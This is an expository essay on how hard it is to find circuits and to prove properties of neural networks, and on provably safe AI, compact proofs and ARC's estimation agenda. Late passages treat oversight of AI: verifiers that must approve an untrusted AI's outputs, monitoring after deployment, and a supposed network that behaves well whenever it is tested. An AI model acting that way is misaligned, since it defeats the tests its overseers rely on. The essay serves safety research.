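| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2 | depth, number of units removed | within any fixed factor |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2 | depth, number of units patched | within any fixed factor |
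| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Sigma-2 | NP-hard, in Sigma-2 | depth, size of the set | within any fixed factor |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | depth, number of units removed | open |
| Responding units | P | not applicable | | |

The results in the fourth column assume that FPT ≠ W[1], and those in the last column assume either that or P ≠ NP. Adolfi and colleagues also sketch an argument, based on further standard conjectures, that no fast algorithm exists even if it is allowed to fail on a few instances or with a small probability.

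A network with few units in total, such as one that is both shallow and narrow, is easy to explain by its internal parts because a program can try every subset of units. The results leave open how hard this is for networks that are narrow but deep.

### A hard network that copies its input

The hardness proof for sufficient circuits starts from the problem of finding a clique of k nodes in a graph. The network has a single input, followed by a layer with one unit per node of the graph and a layer with one unit per edge. On input 1, every node unit outputs 1. The edge unit for nodes u and v computes ReLU(u + v − 1), so it outputs 1 only if the circuit keeps both node units. A clique of k nodes has k(k − 1)/2 edges, and the network outputs 1 if at least that many edge units output 1.

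A sufficient circuit for input 1 must therefore keep k(k − 1)/2 edge units and the node units at their ends. That many edges touch at least k nodes, and they touch exactly k only if those nodes form a clique. With the input and output units included, a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units exists exactly when the graph has a clique of k nodes. If k = 3 and the graph is four nodes joined in a square, any three edges touch all four nodes, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 of the network's 10 units. Adding a diagonal creates a triangle, so a circuit of 8 units is enough.

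If the graph has enough edges, this network copies its input, giving 1 for 1 and 0 for 0. That behavior is easy to describe, but finding the network's smallest circuit is NP-hard, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing among the parts. The depth and weights are the same for every graph, and the size of the circuit depends only on k, so keeping these small doesn't make the problem easier.

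For the Sigma-2 result, Adolfi and colleagues start from a formula that joins several terms with "or" and is always true. The question is whether some k of the terms are enough to make it always true. In

(x and y) or (not x) or (x and not y) or y,

the first term is unnecessary, but no two terms are enough. Their network has its own units for each term, so a circuit that works on every input must keep the units of a set of terms that is always true.

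### What a fast algorithm can still find

One useful relaxation is a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one known unit whose removal makes the output wrong. To find one for a given input, a program lists the units in any order and considers the networks left after removing the first unit, the first two, and so on. Because the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, the output must change from right to wrong when some unit on the list is removed. A binary search finds such a unit in about ten tests for 1,000 units and about 20 for a million.

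The researcher then has a working circuit with one unit whose removal would break it, but all the other units might be superfluous. A good removal order, such as weakest influence first, tends to give smaller circuits but doesn't guarantee them. The same search works for patching.

Finding units that respond to a concept is also fast, since it only requires running the network on all the examples and comparing activations with the threshold. This shows which units correlate with dogs in the given pictures, for example, but not whether they affect the output. Testing that takes only a few more runs. Checking robustness is also feasible for a small region. With 20 suspect units, about a million runs are enough to determine whether any combination of them affects the output on a given input.

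### What published circuits guarantee

Researchers use heuristics to find circuits in language models. ACDC, an algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the model's behaviour barely changes. ACDC resembles the deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons but is less reliable, because adding a unit to a circuit can break the circuit.

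*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which a network combines the outputs of three units, computing y, x and x, by exclusive or. The two copies of x cancel, so the result is y. Removing any one unit breaks the circuit, so deleting units one at a time stops with all three, even though the first unit alone would be enough.

Something similar happens in language models. For one prompt in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness score of 0.267, and adding more connections raised it to around 80. The paper attributes such failures mostly to how the unfaithfulness score interacts with the distribution of importance scores, and less to missing connections.

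Testing every connection of a large model separately takes too many runs, so newer methods estimate each connection's effect. Edge attribution patching runs the model on a prompt and on an altered version of it, and records how much each activation differs. It multiplies that difference by the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes with the activation, to estimate how much swapping the activation would change the score. The method averages these estimates over a set of prompts and builds the circuit from the connections with the largest values.

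In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how stable such circuits are. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks, such as completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. For each task they drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and reran the whole procedure on each. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either. The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts.

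Changing the settings mattered even more. On one task, the circuit from one variant of the method had only 7% overlap with a typical circuit from the others. Some of the noise comes from the gradient estimates, but when Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly for GPT-2 small, a connection's effect still varied between prompts by about half its average. Many of their circuits are also tiny (3 to 33 connections in one Llama model), which may explain part of the error.

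A published circuit of this kind is therefore scored on particular prompts, using a particular method of switching off the rest of the network. The score does not guarantee that the circuit will perform as well on other prompts, or that it is the smallest circuit or the only one.

### Circuits with proofs

A verifier can provide the first of these guarantees for small networks. Hadad and colleagues run the network and the circuit side by side on the same input and use a verifier to check whether their output scores always stay within a set tolerance of each other across a ball of inputs. They use this check as the test in the deletion algorithm. Their experiments used α,β-CROWN on image networks of the kind found in the verification competition. The parts were single units for MNIST and convolutional filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image) for the rest.

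| Images | Circuit size, sampling | Holds throughout the ball | Circuit size, with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 parts | 46.5% | 19.2 parts | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 parts | 19.2% | 15.8 parts | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 parts | 27.6% | 29.6 parts | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 parts | 9.5% | 6.8 parts | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits all hold throughout the ball and are only one to three parts larger on average than the sampled ones. Sampling took less than half a second, so proving a circuit takes thousands of times more computing. The low percentages for sampling may make it look worse than it is, since a circuit fails if its scores drift past the tolerance at a single point, even if the label never changes.

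Setting the other units to 0 is an arbitrary choice, so Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits for every combination of activations those units can take on a region of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with the usual fixed values passed this test. Requiring both guarantees also means that adding a unit to a valid circuit can no longer break it, provided that the region for the other units includes the ball of inputs and any mixture of reachable activations counts as reachable. Deletion then gives a subset-minimal circuit, as it does for sufficient reasons. The link with flipping sets also carries over and gives a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit. In some runs, the circuit found by deletion matched this bound, so it was a smallest valid circuit.

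*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies the stability of the discovery process instead. The method leaves out components whose place in the circuit is unstable. The resulting image-recognition circuits have up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy than the baselines.

The work is at an earlier stage for language models. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified circuits of three and six connections that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. Each task has only 128 possible inputs, so running them all is enough to show that the circuit gives the right answers. The solver makes it possible to also verify claims about continuous changes to the internal activations.

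Somani then tried a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads (components that move information between words). Sparse circuits found in the trained model fell just short of perfect agreement on new prompts, and an exact circuit for the bracket task needed all 144 heads. Somani got the quotation task to work only after rebuilding part of the model, removing its normalisation steps and replacing the relevant heads with short programs. The final circuit has three connections, and a solver verified it on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Somani stresses that the proof covers only the rebuilt model, and only on those prompts.

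### Is an approximate circuit good enough?

Many researchers would accept a circuit that is neither the smallest possible nor a perfect match for the model. For someone who wants to steer a model's behaviour, agreement on 98% of prompts may be enough. The theorems rule out guarantees about how close a circuit's size is to the smallest, but a circuit can be useful without such a guarantee. A random sample of prompts is enough to estimate how often a given circuit agrees with the model. Adolfi and colleagues leave circuits that only roughly reproduce the output to future work, so their results don't settle whether such circuits are easier to find.

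They are less hopeful about trained networks. They think a favorable internal structure could let heuristics succeed in practice, but that the evidence so far is against this, and that complexity helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset fail elsewhere. The claim about complexity seems overstated, because agreement on a sample doesn't imply agreement on other inputs, even if the best circuit is easy to find. The instability that Méloux and colleagues measured could also come from noisy estimates or from several circuits doing the same job. None of this shows that trained networks contain the hard cases from the proofs.

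When a behaviour has several circuits, it is easier to find one, but the circuits are competing explanations. Counting the sufficient circuits of at most a given size is #P-complete. Proofs don't remove the ambiguity either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that verification provides guarantees about a circuit's behaviour but doesn't identify a unique right answer.

Approximate agreement is least useful to someone who wants to remove a behaviour. Suppose an engineer finds the circuit behind an unwanted output and disables it. The model may still produce that output through other circuits that avoid the disabled units, and a high score for the original circuit doesn't show whether such circuits exist. Somani encountered this problem even in the 8,000-parameter model. After a program replaced some of the attention heads, ordinary retraining restored the right answers through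 paths that bypassed the program.

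## Does hardness rule out guarantees for advanced AI systems?

Existing proofs about neural networks cover modest claims, such as how a classifier behaves near one image or what a circuit with three connections does. Some researchers nevertheless want to use mathematical proof to guarantee the safety of far more capable AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call this the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Critics reply that such proofs are infeasible for the systems that matter most, though their main arguments have little to do with computational complexity.

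### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They therefore want programs to carry proofs that they meet a specification, and hardware that runs only programs with such proofs. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design, make and spread a virus. The design program would release only molecules with a safety proof, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones used to spread the virus would start without a proof, so the attack would have to get past all three checks.

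*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing will go wrong, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

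Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct for a computer with finitely many states, since checking every state would prove any true property. But the proof may be too long to write down. For a network with 100 Boolean features, a proof that lists every output in a table would need 2^100 rows. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody will ever have a usable proof of it.

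### Choosing a system that is easy to verify

The NP-hardness of verification does not rule out scaling it to advanced AI, because the theorem concerns methods that must work for every network. A developer needs only one network that is both useful and verifiable. Certified training and additive models already take advantage of this by producing models that are easier to verify, though they sacrifice some accuracy or flexibility.

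Sometimes a developer can guarantee a property without analysing the network. Suppose a network sets a vehicle's speed y, which must never exceed 10. Proving this for the network itself may be infeasible, but adding one more unit to compute 10 − ReLU(10 − y) enforces the limit, because this expression equals y when y is below 10 and equals 10 otherwise. This one-line proof works for any network.

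Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to whole AI systems. If no output takes effect until a verifier has approved it, the AI that produced it can remain a black box. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a good strategy for playing it. Checking that a move is legal requires only the rules, however the player chose the move. The hard part is then writing down the rules for a domain less clearly defined than chess.

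Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks look too messy to verify. They think networks are powerful because they learn well, and that ordinary code could run the learned algorithm just as efficiently. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated tool turned a trained network into Python code for adding numbers. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

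Complexity theory limits this plan. Unless P = NP, no fast tool can translate every network into equivalent code that is fast to verify, for the same reason that none can turn every network into a decision tree. Any fast tool must therefore fail on some networks or change what they compute. A developer could accept either if the resulting program still worked well, but nobody has shown that it would for anything like a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late.

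In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds argues that anyone who built verified software *instead* of generally capable AI would lose out to competitors. Whether they would depends on how much capability remains after translation into code, and an addition program provides little evidence about that.

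### Proofs that come with the program

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. The developer supplies a program and a proof that it meets a specification, and the user runs a simple checker on the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language MetaMath that is only 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

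This lets people use proofs from an AI that nobody trusts, because an incorrect proof fails the check. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Finding proofs has also become much easier. In 2022, a Meta system proved 82.6% of the MetaMath theorems in a test, and AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of new results, such as OpenAI's October 2026 proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

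However, a checker is fast only relative to the length of the proof. If a proof splits into 2^60 cases, a computer that checks a billion cases per second needs 36 years. A better AI can find a short proof sooner only if one exists. Tegmark and Omohundro note that dividing a proof into lemmas makes the search exponentially easier. With two options at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion candidate proofs. Splitting the proof into two separate lemmas of 20 steps each cuts this to about two million, but the finished proof still has 40 steps. If NP ≠ coNP, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any efficiently checkable format, so no AI prover can supply one.

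Requiring a certificate helps mainly because the developer has to search for the proof and can change the system. A developer who can't prove a property of one network can simplify that network, train another or add a safeguard like the speed limit. Users then receive only systems for which a short enough proof exists. Dalrymple and colleagues add that specifications and verification methods are reusable, so later systems should take less work to verify, though each still needs its own proof.

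### The specification problem

The robustness property that verifiers check is a one-line formula about a ball around an input, but there is no similar formula for "harmless". Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the person who receives it and on many facts about the world, so the specification requires a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

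Replacing harm with something easier to measure is risky too, because the measure may match people's judgements in ordinary cases but stop matching them once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications that use a neural network to recognise some concepts, such as pedestrians. But the proof would then cover only what that network recognises, and the verifier would have to analyse two networks instead of one.

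The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the physical world precisely enough to turn them into such a system. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

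Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial state. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says proposals for this kind of proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

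A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposals are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest starting with DNA machines that can't make certain known pathogens, and a sequence can be compared with a list without simulating a body. But they also describe an AI that would reject any sequence usable for making pathogens or toxic substances. Dickson's objection applies only to this second proposal, which is the one that might stop a new virus.

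Dickson also asks how a user could know that the machine in the laboratory matches the design in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet may have no way to find out. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but they list a formal theory of tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about world models that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs states them openly. A guarantee can also account for possible errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying a system for limited periods, monitoring it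 for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a backup if they appear. The two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest, since Dickson thinks that proofs may at best cover rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

### Compact proofs

Even when a specification is available, a proof may be too long, and understanding the network might shorten it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They wanted to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 64^4 inputs (about 16.8 million), rather than study the neighbourhood of one input.

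The obvious proof is to run the model on every input. To find a shorter one, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models choose the largest number. A model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. The positions of the numbers hardly matter.

This structure lets a proof check many inputs at once. For the input (5, 9, 40, 12), the proof checks simpler inputs that contain the largest number (40), the last number (12), and at most one of the others. If the model is right on all of these, a convexity argument shows that it is right on the original input too. The proof therefore covers combinations of three numbers instead of four, and doesn't treat every order separately. Even shorter proofs check only two numbers at a time.

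| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, without the regrouping trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The loss still matters because a limit of 95.3% allows mistakes on almost 800,000 inputs without identifying them.

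The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they use worst-case values for anything they don't calculate. The regrouping trick recovers some of the loss. Suppose one part of a model contributes −10y and another contributes 10y + z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The lowest total is 0. Minimizing each part separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because the first minimum requires y = 1 and the second requires y = 0. Moving the second part's average over z, which is 10y + ½, into the first part turns the first part into ½ and the second into z − ½. Their minima are ½ and −½, which sum to 0.

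For proofs of the same length, more faithful explanations tended to give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations obtained by other methods. If an explanation is bad, the resulting guarantee is weak but still true.

Small unexplained errors are a serious obstacle to scaling this up. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and a single simple pattern describes that product almost perfectly. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting bound was useless. A hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate, and suggest estimating the typical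 case instead of proving a bound on the worst case.

### Estimates without proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, is trying to develop such estimates. It aims to predict how often a network will fail catastrophically, including in ways too rare to appear in tests, and then to train the network to make those failures rarer. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Estimating the three events' probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the catastrophe would take about 10^18.

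ARC wants these estimates to come from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 20 Boolean inputs, and a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0. If 100 tested inputs all give 1, sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's kind of estimator would change only the 100 known values and return 100/2^20, about 0.0001. It would return 1 only if given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This approach is meant for a network that may have learned to behave well whenever someone tests it, though it looks unreasonable for an ordinary one.

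The explanation need not make sense to a person and may be as long as the network's list of weights. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some estimator with a suitable explanation can match the accuracy of sampling in about the same time. The hardness of exact counting doesn't refute this, because the estimator, like sampling, only needs to be approximate. But telling a probability of zero from a tiny one remains hard in the worst case. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks because they have so much structure.

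So far, the strongest result concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that estimates a network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution. For example, a hidden unit might compute ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum then has standard deviation 5, and a standard formula gives the unit's average output as 5/√(2π), about 2, without running the network on any inputs. The algorithm makes such calculations layer by layer. It tracks the units' means and how the units vary together, and uses further numbers called cumulants to correct for departures from a normal distribution.

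Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth with n units per layer, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The theorem assumes a small required error and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 gave similar results. For the same amount of arithmetic, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

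The method is especially good at estimating rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with that much computation would almost always find no such event and give an estimate of zero. But these guarantees don't extend to trained networks. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked slightly less well than ordinary training.

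In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi doubts that explaining trained networks is feasible. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the model explains why. An explanation must therefore accept some facts as given. But if it also accepts as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it is useless for detecting deception, and Matolcsi sees no clear way to draw the line. A search for the deepest explanation could also waste effort rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, even if the model knows only that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth.

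In a 2026 reply, ARC says that facts about the inputs may be taken as given, but everything the network computes from them needs an explanation. This makes the plan clearer and more ambitious. In another 2026 account, an ARC researcher admits that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a better estimate.

Scrambled programs are another source of hardness. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code provides no useful information beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would not help explain it. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording structure as it forms.

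In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. However, he thinks it is more likely than not that finding these explanations is much harder than finding the phenomena by training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Even full success would produce estimates rather than proofs, so ARC is pursuing a weaker guarantee for much larger systems.

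### What a law can require

The difference between a perfect answer and a useful one also matters for laws that give people a right to an explanation. Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made entirely by computer that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The text doesn't mention the shortest explanation, or any guarantee that the stated factors were enough to determine the result.

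The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it may be adequate to explain how much different personal data would have changed the result.

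This is close to the question of minimum change required, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks. But credit applications are small. If a form has 20 fields with 100 possible values each, there are about 1.9 million ways to change one or two of them, and a computer can run a small network on them all. If changing income alone would have led to approval, the lender can tell the applicant so, and an auditor can confirm it by running the network once. If no change to one or two fields is enough, the lender can report a change to more fields without proving that it is the smallest.

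A duty to give the smallest sufficient reason would be much harder to meet. For some networks nobody could comply in a reasonable time, and an auditor would need a verifier even to check the lender's answer. A law could more sensibly require a subset-minimal reason, which existing tools can compute for many small models.

Hardness is also a weak excuse for a lender who gives no explanation, because the lender chose the model. With a linear classifier, it is easy to compute both the smallest sufficient reason for a decision and the smallest change to the input that would reverse it. If the linear classifier is less accurate, a legislator has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation, which is not a question complexity theory can settle.
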